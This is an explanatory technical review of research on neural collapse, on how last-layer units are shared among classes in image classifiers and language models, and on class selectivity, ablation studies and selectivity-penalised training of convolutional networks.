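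When the class means are only nearly orthogonal, a unit's low average activation on a class can also hide strong responses to a few pictures, because activations vary within the class. Suppose that a unit has an average activation of 0.05 on a class of 5,000 pictures. It might respond weakly to all of them, or have an activation of 5 on 50 unusual pictures and zero on the rest. Such strong responses could be more common on new pictures, whose features usually vary more within a class.

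### Assigning units to classes in advance

Researchers can also make units class-specific by design. In *Fixed Non-Negative Orthogonal Classifier*, Kim and Kim (2024) chose final-layer weights that are non-negative and orthogonal between classes, and kept them fixed during training. The argument for class-specific units then applies to the weights instead of the features, so each unit can have a positive weight for at most one class. They call this feature dimension separation.

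With four units and two classes, for example, the weights could be (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) for cat and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) for car. If the features come from a ReLU, a cat picture's score for car can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only if units 3 and 4 are both inactive. Kim and Kim prove that, under limits on the features, the best features for each class point in the same direction as its weights. Each unit is then active only for the class where its weight is nonzero.

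They call this zero-mean neural collapse because they measure class means from zero instead of from the global mean. The fixed weights connect each unit to only one class score, unlike the weights in Dang and colleagues' model.

Kim and Kim report that the separation improved performance in continual learning, where a network learns new classes over time without forgetting old ones, and on datasets with classes of unequal size. This suggests that a network can classify well when each class has its own units. Because the researchers imposed this assignment, the result is not evidence that ordinary training produces it.

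### Measuring how many classes a unit serves

A literature search found no study that counts how many classes activate each last-layer unit in a collapsed classifier. The closest measurements come from networks trained without class labels.

Wang and colleagues compared two versions of SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture. Its loss depends only on dot products between features, so it too stays the same when all the features are rotated together. In the standard version, nearly every unit had a non-zero activation on every picture, and the pictures that activated a unit most strongly often came from very different classes, such as deer and airplanes. The other version used a ReLU to make the features non-negative, and about 90% of its units were inactive on any given picture.

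Wang and colleagues also found that class consistency, the share of the pictures activating a unit that belong to its most frequent class, was higher with the ReLU. This supports the idea that non-negativity makes units more class-specific. But these networks were trained without the class labels that neural collapse depends on, and a unit with higher consistency can still respond to more than one class. In some cases, the ReLU also left many units unused, for example 86 out of 512.

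The same approach would work for collapsed classifiers, but the result would depend on the measure. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) counts a unit as active if its activation exceeds 0.00001 in magnitude. A unit with an activation of 1 on every cat picture and 0.001 on every picture from nine other classes of the same size would count as active on all ten classes, so its class consistency would be only 10%.

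The paper's other measure, semantic entropy, gives a more useful answer here. One version of it uses the unit's average activation on each class. If p_c is class c's share of the total of these averages, the entropy is

−Σ_c p_c log p_c.

The entropy of a unit's responses across classes, measured in nats, is 0 for a unit that responds to only one class and 2.30 for a unit that responds equally to ten. The unit in the example scores about 0.07, which correctly indicates that it is almost entirely specific to cats. In the collapsed layer with four classes, every unit scores 0.69, the value for a unit that responds equally to two classes.

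## When classes must share units

The argument for class-specific units requires orthogonal class means, and a layer can have no more of these than it has units. When classes outnumber units, some units must respond to several classes. Training can also favour shared units even when a layer has enough units for each class to have its own.

### Counting units and classes

In a layer of p units, at most p non-zero vectors can be orthogonal (at right angles) to each other. If activations are non-negative, orthogonal classes can't share an active unit. Each class needs at least one, so p units are enough for at most p classes. One more class could leave every unit at zero, but then its mean would be zero.

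A ResNet18 has 512 units in its last hidden layer. That is enough for each of CIFAR10's ten classes to have its own units, but not for each of ImageNet's thousand. If every ImageNet class activates at least one unit, each unit responds to at least about two classes on average.

Networks can classify correctly without orthogonal class means. Suppose that each class activates two units, always equally strongly, and no two classes have the same pair. With p units there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, so 45 units give 990 pairs and 46 give 1,035, which is enough for a thousand classes. Each of the 46 units can pair with 45 others, so it can respond to up to 45 classes.

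A linear classifier can decode this code by adding the activations of each class's two units. If active units have an activation of 1, the correct class scores 2, the 88 classes that share one unit with it score 1, and all others score 0. Multiplying the weights by ten gives the correct class a probability of about 99.6%.

Layer D in the first section is a small code of this kind. Here, as in Layer D, a unit can be necessary for recognising a class without being specific to it. If an experimenter sets one of a class's two units to zero, the remaining unit fits up to 45 classes equally well.

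Sharing units brings the classes closer together. If we scale the class means to length one, two classes that share a unit have a cosine of 0.5, compared with 0 for orthogonal classes. In a more extreme code, two units can represent any number of classes as points on a quarter circle, with each class's weight vector aimed at that class's point. This code can separate the classes without noise, but with a thousand classes, neighbouring points would be only 0.09 degrees apart and the correct score would exceed the next by about a millionth, so very small amounts of noise would cause errors.

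### What replaces the simplex

A simplex ETF with C corners needs at least C − 1 dimensions. With fewer, the class means can't all be equally far apart, so training must produce some other arrangement. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, worked out that arrangement for networks in which every feature vector and weight vector has length one and which divide their scores by a small number, the temperature, before applying the softmax.

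The temperature matters because scores between vectors of length one can't exceed 1. With a hundred classes, scoring the correct class 1 and the others 0 gives the correct class a probability of only 2.7%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 raises this to 99.6%.

As the temperature approaches zero, the best class vectors form what Jiang and colleagues call a softmax code. This arrangement maximizes the smallest distance between any class vector and the convex hull of the others, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains all those other vectors. For four classes in two dimensions, the corners of a square achieve a distance of 1, while a rectangle with corners at 0, 60, 180 and 240 degrees on the unit circle achieves 0.87. When the space has enough dimensions for a simplex, the simplex is the softmax code.

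In generalised neural collapse, the features of a class still shrink to a point and the weights still align with the class means, but a softmax code replaces the simplex. Jiang and colleagues proved this for the unconstrained features model under some technical conditions. They also trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR100 with its last hidden layer cut to 10 units, giving ten classes per unit. The network approached all three properties at small temperatures, which it also needed for high test accuracy. When they used weight decay instead of fixed lengths, the features were neither equally long nor equally spaced, so the result doesn't apply directly to ordinary training.

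Which class goes to which corner matters in a softmax code but not in a simplex, where all corners are equally far apart. Jiang and colleagues found that networks tend to put similar classes, such as cats and dogs, closer together than dissimilar ones, such as cats and trucks. Forcing a different assignment made the networks worse.

### Two classes on one axis

Softmax codes are hard to work out in general, but Alcala and Andreeva characterise all of them for layers of d units with between d + 2 and 2d classes. The simplest example puts the classes at plus and minus one on each axis. These points are the corners of a square in two dimensions and of an octahedron in three. The general name for the shape is an orthoplex. Three units can hold six classes in this way:

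| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Frog | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each unit represents two classes and separates them by its sign. A ReLU would turn every −1 into 0, so car, ship and frog would all have the features (0, 0, 0) and no classifier could tell them apart.

A layer that ends in a ReLU can't form any softmax code in this range. Alcala and Andreeva prove that an arrangement in this range is a softmax code exactly when no two class vectors have a positive cosine. ReLU outputs are non-negative, so the cosines can't be negative either. The class vectors would therefore all have to be orthogonal, but d units have room for only d orthogonal vectors, and there are more than d classes.

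Adding 1 to every activation would remove the negative numbers, and biases in the final classifier could compensate for the shift. But cat would become (2, 1, 1) and car (0, 1, 1), so unit 1 would be active for every class except car. The vectors would also no longer have length one.

The optimal arrangement isn't always unique. With four units and six classes, one softmax code combines a tetrahedron in three dimensions with two opposite points in the fourth. Another puts one triangle in each of two perpendicular planes. Alcala and Andreeva show that very low temperatures favour the first kind of code and high temperatures favour the second. Any rotation of a softmax code is also a softmax code, so even without a ReLU, the theory doesn't imply that two opposite classes share one unit. Little is known about what happens with more than 2d classes.

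### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, so each token in its vocabulary is a class. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for neural collapse in 230 small transformers with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. They trained the models for up to ten epochs on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by larger language models. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, but the widest models had only 1,024 units in the last layer. Even if each token activated only one unit, each of those units would have to respond to more than 28 tokens on average.

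Language also differs from the 2020 image datasets in that some tokens are far more common than others and the same text can have several continuations. For example, more than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma comes next in only about three-quarters of these. No model can predict every token correctly, so training never reaches zero error.

Wu and Papyan compared models of different sizes and training lengths. They also trained 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of the training data, and tested whether the copies with more collapse had a lower loss on new text. The last column of the table shows the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance.

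| Property | With larger models and longer training | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small spread within each token's features | Improved | 0.049 |
| Class means of equal length | Improved | 0.49 |
| Equal angles between class means | Average cosine fell to about 0.001, but cosines became more uneven | 0.03 |
| Class means spread evenly over a sphere | Improved steadily | 0.0002 |
| Weights aligned with class means | No consistent improvement | 0.006 |
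| Same degree of alignment for every token | Improved, especially with width | 0.98 |
| Agreement with the nearest class mean | Improved | 0.0001 |

The class means therefore spread out as the models grew, without approaching a simplex, and the weights didn't align with the means. The comparison between copies suggests that some forms of collapse are associated with better prediction even at a fixed model size, but it covers only one small architecture trained for one epoch.

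The improvement in the first row may be partly an artefact of the measure. The usual measure divides the variance within two classes by the squared distance between their means, but Wu and Papyan divide by that squared distance twice. If all features double in length, the usual ratio stays the same but theirs falls to a quarter. They report that class means grew longer with width and training, which would lower their measure even if the usual ratio did not change.

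Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, reports that the same extra factor produced a spurious hundredfold trend in an earlier version of the paper. The new version measures shares of the total variance, which don't depend on the length of the features. It covers 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For text from Wikipedia, Abrahao grouped the activations in the second-to-last layer by the token that came next. Under full collapse, none of the variance would lie within the groups. The within-group share was between 79% and 91% in 13 of the models and 69% in GPT-2 XL. Larger models weren't consistently more collapsed. The share was 83% in the smallest Pythia model and 89% in the largest.

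Abrahao also points out that an average cosine close to −1/(C − 1) is no evidence of a simplex. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if they have equal length, the average cosine between them is exactly −1/(C − 1) whatever their arrangement. Only the differences between individual cosines can show whether the angles are equal.

There is a good reason for language models not to collapse completely. Suppose that a comma follows two different passages, but it had a probability of 75% after the first and 50% after the second. If both passages had the same features, the final classifier would have to give the comma the same probability in both cases. Abrahao turns this into a lower limit for a choice between two tokens:

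D ≥ 16q(1 − q)I / R².

D is the average squared distance of the features from their mean, and q is the average probability of the first token. I is the information, in nats, that the context gives about the choice, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' weight vectors. If q is 0.5, I is 0.1 and R is 1, D must be at least 0.4.

The limit explains why some spread is necessary, but not most of the spread in these models. In 286 pairs of tokens, the variance of the difference between the two scores was typically 21 times the theoretical minimum. When Abrahao grouped similar tokens into categories, the distance between the tokens' means was larger in categories where context mattered more. The variance within single tokens, by far the largest share, showed no such relationship. This variance may still hold useful information about the context, but the correlation doesn't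 show that it does.

Neither study looked at single units. Sharing is unavoidable at these vocabulary sizes, but the measurements don't show which tokens share a unit.

### Rare classes that merge

Classes in a pair code share units but remain distinguishable. When some classes are much rarer than others, training can make the rare ones identical to each other. Fang, He and colleagues call this minority collapse in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021). Their model is a version of the unconstrained features model that limits the average squared length of the features and weights instead of penalising it.

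They considered a group of common classes and a group of rare ones, with the same number of pictures for every class in a group. As the ratio of pictures per common class to pictures per rare class grew, the angles between the rare classes' weight vectors shrank. In their numerical solutions, these vectors became identical once the ratio passed a threshold. They proved that the differences between the vectors approach zero as the ratio goes to infinity, but not that they reach zero at a finite ratio. The threshold is lower when the limits on length are tighter or when there are fewer rare classes.

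Separating rare classes does little to lower the loss. If seven classes have 5,000 pictures each and three have only five each, the rare classes make up 0.04% of the pictures. If the network gives each of the three rare classes a probability of one third on a picture from any of them, its loss on that picture is log 3, or about 1.1. Across all the rare pictures, this adds only about 0.0005 to the average loss. The network can lower the loss more by using the available length to separate the common classes.

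Fang and colleagues then tested the prediction on VGG and ResNet networks trained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. The rare classes' weight vectors did merge, and for a VGG network on CIFAR10 the threshold was close to the predicted one. Merging also prevents training from reaching zero error, so these networks never enter the terminal phase.

Once the rare classes have identical weight vectors, each unit adds the same amount to every rare class's score. In a model without biases, those scores are therefore always equal. The same features are then best for every rare class, so their features also coincide at the optimum, and a unit that responds to one rare class responds equally to all of them. In Dang and colleagues' model with non-negative features, very small classes have no active units, so their features are all zero and the classes are indistinguishable.

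### Sharing when there is room

In the cases so far, units had to serve several classes because there were too few units, or failed to separate classes because some classes had too few pictures. Classes can also share units when neither condition holds. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, found a case where training favours shared units even though each class could have its own.

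The unconstrained features model can be extended to several layers by placing a stack of ordinary ReLU layers with penalised weights on top of the free features. If collapse occurs in every layer of this model, the class means are orthogonal in every layer, so each layer has to carry as many independent directions as there are classes. The number of independent directions in a matrix is its rank.

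With several layers, each extra direction adds a lot to the sum of squared weights. Without the ReLU, if M matrices in a row have to pass on a signal of strength s, this sum is smallest when each matrix multiplies the signal by s^(1/M), which gives a total of M·s^(2/M). The table compares two directions of strength 1 with a single direction of strength 2.

| Matrices in a row | Two directions of strength 1 | One direction of strength 2 |
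|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 |

With one matrix, spreading the signal over two directions gives a smaller weight penalty than concentrating it in one. The reverse is true with more than two matrices, and the resulting tendency to use few directions is called low-rank bias.

Súkeník and colleagues constructed a solution that turns out to be a pair code. For ten classes, it uses five kinds of unit in the intermediate layers, and each class activates a different pair of them. Each unit is active for four classes, however many units the layer has, because extra units only repeat the five patterns. The rank is five instead of ten, and for K classes it is roughly √(2K).

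The last hidden layer has to separate the classes again. Its units add up the activations of three kinds of unit from the layer before and subtract those of the other two. Take the unit that computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − h₄ − h₅).

With ten classes, each unit in the last hidden layer is active for three of them. One unit, for example, is active for the classes coded by the pairs 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, and its summed input is zero or negative for every other class. With six classes, the same construction makes each unit in this layer active for only one class, although units in the preceding layers are still active for three.

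The theorem shows that this code has a lower loss than full collapse if the model has at least four weight matrices and six classes, or three weight matrices and ten classes. It assumes squared-error loss and at least as many units as classes in every layer. It doesn't show that the pair code is optimal, but Súkeník and colleagues prove that in any optimal solution, all pictures of a class have the same last-layer features. NC1 can therefore hold exactly at the optimum while the class means are far from orthogonal.

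Gradient descent found such solutions too. With four fully connected layers added to a ResNet20 and a penalty on only those layers and their inputs, the class means for CIFAR10 had a rank of 5 or 6 instead of 10, and some runs reached the pair code itself. One MNIST run with ordinary weight decay and five added layers also reached it. The code was identified from the dot products between class means, which are enough to show that classes share units, because non-negative vectors can have a positive dot product only if at least one unit is active in both.

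These experiments used strong weight decay, and full collapse is more common with ordinary settings. Garrod and Keating (2024) offer an explanation for this in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, using a version of the model with cross-entropy loss and no ReLU. Full collapse is again not the best solution in this version, except with few classes or few layers. One better solution arranges the classes in opposite pairs, like the orthoplex, so ten classes need only five directions.

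Yet when the penalty is small, gradient descent can settle at a collapsed solution, because the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction from there. The difference in loss between collapsed and low-rank solutions also becomes negligible. As the layers get wider, the set of weights that produce collapse gains dimensions faster than the set that produces a low-rank solution. Garrod and Keating suggest that this makes collapse easier to find, and in their experiments wider layers did collapse more often. They present this as a heuristic argument, since the size of a set of solutions doesn't determine how often training reaches it.

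Low-rank bias also depends on the architecture. It arises when every weight matrix has to pass on the whole signal, as in a plain stack of layers. In a ResNet, skip connections carry existing directions past each block, so the block's weights don't have to. The later proof that collapse is optimal in deep ResNets therefore doesn't contradict these results. These shared units are most likely in networks that end in several plain layers and have strong weight decay.

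## Class selectivity: measuring and testing single units

Comparing the number of units with the number of classes shows when classes have to share units, but not what each unit in a trained network responds to. Researchers often measure this with the class selectivity index, a single number for how strongly a unit prefers one class to the rest. They have also tested whether networks depend on selective units, either by removing units after training or by making units more or less selective during training.

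### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the index from measures that neuroscientists use for brain cells. It starts from a unit's average activation on the test pictures of each class. If μ_max is the highest of these averages and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes, the index is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

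For a convolutional unit, the class selectivity index uses the activation averaged over all positions in the image. When measured after a ReLU, the index ranges from 0, if the unit's average activation is the same for every class, to 1, if the unit is active for only one class.

Take a unit with an activation of 1 on every picture of k classes and 0 on all other pictures. With C classes in total, μ_max is 1 and μ_rest is (k − 1)/(C − 1), so the index is

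(C − k) / (C + k − 2).

A unit that is active for only one class scores 1. A unit that is equally active for two of four classes scores 0.5, like every unit in the earlier example of a collapsed layer with four classes. But a unit that is equally active for two of 1,000 classes scores 0.998, because averaging the second class's activation over 999 classes brings it close to zero.

A high index therefore does not show that a unit responds to only one class. The problem is worst when there are many classes. In the pair code for a thousand classes, a unit that responds to 45 of them would still have an index of 0.92.

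Precision and recall describe such units better. Both depend on a chosen class and a threshold for the unit's activation. Precision is the share of pictures above the threshold that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's pictures that are above the threshold. The table assumes classes of equal size, activations of 0 or 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

| The unit is active for | Index | Precision | Recall |
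|---|---|---|---|
| one class, on all its pictures | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| two of four classes | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| two of 1,000 classes | 0.998 | 50% | 100% |
| 50 of 1,000 classes | 0.91 | 2% | 100% |
| one class, on 5% of its pictures | 1.0 | 100% | 5% |

Only the unit in the first row detects a class. The index is also 1 for the unit in the last row, which misses 95% of its class.

A low index can also mislead, as Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*. If a unit has an activation of 0.9 on every picture of one class and 0.8 on all others, its index is only 0.06, even though a threshold of 0.85 separates that class perfectly.

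They found the first problem in a real network, AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. One unit in its last hidden layer had an index of 0.813 for maypoles. When they calculated the index for chainsaws instead, it was 0.808. This was typical of units in that layer, which averaged 0.848 for their preferred class and 0.831 for the runner-up.

Morcos and colleagues knew the index was imperfect, because a unit with a little information about every class scores low. So they repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, and got similar results.

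### Selectivity in shallow and deep layers

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, used a different index to compare the layers of VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers that was also trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they counted the number of classes, M, among the 100 pictures that activated it most strongly. Their index is (100 − M)/99, which is 1 if all the pictures belong to the same class and 0 if each belongs to a different one.

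They found no class selectivity in the shallow layers. In the third layer, about 5% of units were quite selective. In the fifth, more than half scored above 0.6, and for about 20% of units, the pictures that activated them most strongly came from fewer than 20 classes.

These are loose standards for a class detector. A score of 0.6 still allows about 40 classes, and the index uses only the top 100 pictures. Morcos and colleagues used a different index and also found that selectivity increased with depth, in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet.

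In AlexNet, Gale and colleagues measured an average class selectivity index of 0.49 in the last convolutional layer and about 0.85 in the two fully connected layers after it. Part of this increase may come from units outputting zero more often. A unit that outputs zero for most pictures has a low μ_rest, which raises the index even if the unit responds to only a few pictures of its preferred class.

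### The search for class detectors

Gale and colleagues tested whether any hidden unit in AlexNet could be called an object detector. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet images through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then examined 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers, which are the convolutional layer conv5 and the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7.

They also tested whether people could recognise what units respond to. For each unit, an image generator produced 100 pictures designed to activate it as strongly as possible. Five or six volunteers judged whether the pictures in each set had an object, animal or place in common. For comparison, the volunteers also judged pictures for the output units, which match classes by design.

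| Test | Layer | Units that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index above 0.9 | fc7 | 1,487 of 2,239 (66%) |
| More than 90% of the 60 strongest pictures belong to one class | fc7 | 14 of 2,239 (0.6%) |
| Every picture of one class activates the unit more than any other picture | conv5, fc6 and fc7 | 0 of 5,210 |
| At least 80% of volunteers see a common object | conv5 | 4.3% |
| At least 80% of volunteers see a common object | fc6 | 3.1% |
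| At least 80% of volunteers see a common object | output | 59.3% |

Two-thirds of the units in fc7 therefore count as selective under one test and none under another. The volunteers' test is strict, because even the output units passed it only 59% of the time, but hidden units did far worse. When volunteers agreed on an object in the pictures for an fc6 unit, that object matched the class of the real picture that activated the unit most strongly only 23% of the time.

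The units that came closest to detecting a class responded to monarch butterflies. For one unit in fc6, 59 of the 60 pictures that activated it most strongly showed monarchs. But the data contained 1,241 monarch pictures, so those 59 were only 5% of the class, and 72 monarch pictures didn't activate the unit at all. To find the best possible case, Gale and colleagues set each unit's threshold just high enough to exclude every picture from other classes. At those thresholds, the highest recall for any unit was 8%.

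Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs but also more of the other pictures. Fewer than two in a thousand pictures were monarchs, so a threshold that only 1% of the other pictures exceed would let through about 7,200 of them, nearly six for every monarch. High precision is therefore hard for any single unit to achieve in a data set with a thousand classes. The rarity of monarchs doesn't explain the low recall, which shows that the network must recognise most monarchs with the help of other units.

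Gale and colleagues also checked 49 units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. On average, pictures of buses activated these units more strongly than other pictures did. But for each unit, at most 58 of the 100 pictures that activated it most strongly were of buses.

Perfect detectors can develop in other kinds of network. Gale and colleagues cite earlier work by Bowers and colleagues on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Some units in these networks responded more strongly to every item with a particular letter than to any item without it. Such units appeared when the network had to recall several words together, but not when it learned words one at a time, possibly because overlapping codes for several words would blend into an ambiguous pattern. The recurrent networks were also much smaller than AlexNet, so size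 could instead explain why their results differed from AlexNet's.

AlexNet's last hidden layer has 4,096 units, enough for each class to have four of its own, so a lack of units can't explain the missing detectors. These results also don't contradict the argument that collapse with orthogonal class means makes units class-specific. The network classified only a little over half of the pictures correctly, which suggests that it was far from the terminal phase of training.

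### Removing units and measuring overall performance

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether selective units matter more to a network's performance. They set a unit's activation to zero on every test image, measured how much the loss rose, and repeated this for the other units. They then compared the increase in loss with each unit's class selectivity index.

In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095. (It would be 1 if removing a more selective unit always did more damage, and −1 if it always did less.) In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others.

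Deeper units were more selective, and removing them did less damage in all three networks, so combining the layers could by itself produce a negative correlation between selectivity and importance. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found most of the negative relationship in the early layers and no relationship in the later ones. The result is better evidence that selectivity doesn't predict importance than that selectivity is harmful.

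Batch normalisation gave the researchers a second reason to suspect that selectivity is harmful. This technique rescales activations using their average and spread over a batch of pictures, and it often helps networks train and generalise. Networks trained with it on CIFAR-10 had units that were much less selective, and they were more robust when the researchers removed many units. The units' activations also contained more information about the class, presumably because they distinguished several classes instead of singling out one. But batch normalisation changes training in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of selectivity.

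### How a class can suffer while accuracy survives

Removing a single unit can severely reduce a network's accuracy on a few classes while barely changing its overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, using an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

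If all classes have the same number of test pictures, the overall drop is the average of the drops for single classes:

overall drop = (1/C) Σ_c (drop for class c).

With 365 classes, a drop of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Even if the network went from recognising every picture of a class to recognising none, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points. Small gains in other classes, which Zhou and colleagues also observed, can make the overall drop even smaller.

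For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, for waterfalls. These figures are for the worst-affected of 365 classes, so some large drops would be likely whatever the researchers removed. They therefore repeated the experiment with random directions by rotating the activations, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating them back. Removing a random direction generally lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing a unit did.

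Zhou and colleagues confirmed that highly selective units mattered less for overall accuracy, but found that removing them caused larger losses in the worst-affected class. Both findings make sense if a selective unit contributes a lot to only a few classes, while an unselective unit contributes a little to many.

A unit's selectivity only partly predicts which class will be worst affected. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. It was right for about 38% of the units in new copies of the network, which is far better than random guessing.

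Classes also depended on more than one unit. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by an average of 28 points after five units were removed and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, carried out a similar experiment on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, which also sorted pictures into 365 kinds of place. To measure accuracy on a single class, they used a balanced test in which the network had to tell that class from all the others, so guessing would score 50%. They ranked the units by importance on training pictures and measured the damage on new ones. These are the results for ski resorts:

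| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. None of them detected ski resorts themselves, so the network combined several concepts to recognise the class. Repeating the test for every class gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

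If each of 365 classes relies on 20 units, exclusive groups would require 7,300 units. There are only 512, so each unit belongs to about 14 groups on average. The drop in overall accuracy for ski resorts also suggests that classes share units. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, but ski resorts alone could have lowered it by at most 0.27, so other classes must have lost accuracy as well.

Bau and colleagues found that the units that were easiest to interpret tended to be important for many classes, while units that mattered to only one class or none were harder to interpret. A unit can therefore have a clear meaning without corresponding to a single class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units are important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

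### Objections to ablation

Removing one unit may do little damage because other units supply the same information, as in layer B of the first section. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that such redundancy can make an important property look useless.

Researchers can answer this objection by removing several units together, as in the experiments on places. Doing so also affects the conclusion about selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that a 2018 study confirmed the results of Morcos and colleagues for single units, but that selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when units were removed cumulatively.

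Ablating a unit can also create activations that the later layers never received in training, so the damage might come from the unusual input and not from the missing information. In their CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues compared replacing a unit's activation with zero and replacing it with the unit's average activation. Using the average did more damage.

For a unit that is usually inactive, zero is a more natural value than its average activation. The monarch unit in fc6 was at zero on about 83% of the pictures, including some of monarchs, so it rarely takes its average value. Still, zero is not a neutral choice for every unit, and removing many units together can create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. Comparing the result with the effect of removing random units or directions, as Zhou and colleagues did, partly guards against this problem.

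Whatever replacement value researchers choose, ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether a network trained without selective units could have done just as well. This is because the other units adapted to the removed unit's presence during training.

### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos addressed that question by making selectivity part of the loss. They trained convolutional networks to minimise

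cross-entropy − α × (average class selectivity index).

They averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, excluding the output layer. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The table shows the results of penalising selectivity.

| Network | Data set | Reduction in average index | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | +2.0 points |
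| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no clear change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR10 | by a factor of 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR10 | by a factor of about 20 | about −2 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR10 | by a factor of 5 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR10 | by a factor of 10 | about −1 point |

Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose from 51.57% to 53.60%, averaged over 20 training runs, and this gain was much larger than the uncertainty in either figure. Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and a strong reward lowered the ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

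This is stronger evidence than ablation that networks don't need highly selective units, because the networks could adapt to having fewer of them. The improvement in accuracy is less certain to generalise, since it appeared on only one of the two data sets.

A network could also satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of losing it. In one of two checks for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, a method whose result doesn't change when a layer's activations are rotated or shifted. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so the penalty had done more than rotate the activations.

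Second, they searched each layer for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. Overall, the selectivity of these combinations fell as the penalty grew, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, even though the penalty made single units there less selective. The final classifier can use only linear combinations of units, so the layers just before it have to keep the classes apart in some direction.

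Changing selectivity can also affect robustness. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes a later experiment in which reducing selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruptions of the input. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same work found that increasing selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, which use small changes designed to cause errors.

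### Selective units early in training

It is unclear why networks learn selective units if they can do without them. To find out, Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks over 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. These networks have four blocks of layers, which the researchers call modules.

Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In the first three, it fell over the next few epochs and then settled at a lower level, while in the last module it stayed high.

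The researchers then removed units, starting with the most selective, at different stages of training. In the first and third modules, this did more damage in the early epochs than later, although removing units in random order always did more damage. The pattern was less clear in the second module.

In the last module, however, removing the most selective units was more damaging throughout training than removing random ones. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and damage in later layers, but they removed one unit at a time and measured the loss. Ranadive and colleagues removed units cumulatively and measured accuracy, so redundancy may explain part of the disagreement. The last module is the most relevant to what neural collapse implies, and its results suggest caution about applying findings from earlier layers to the end of a network.

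To test whether the early peak matters, the researchers added Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three modules, with α set to −20. Networks penalized from the start reached clearly lower accuracy. Those penalized only after five epochs did almost as well as ordinary networks, and starting the penalty after a single epoch was also nearly harmless. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs did not help.

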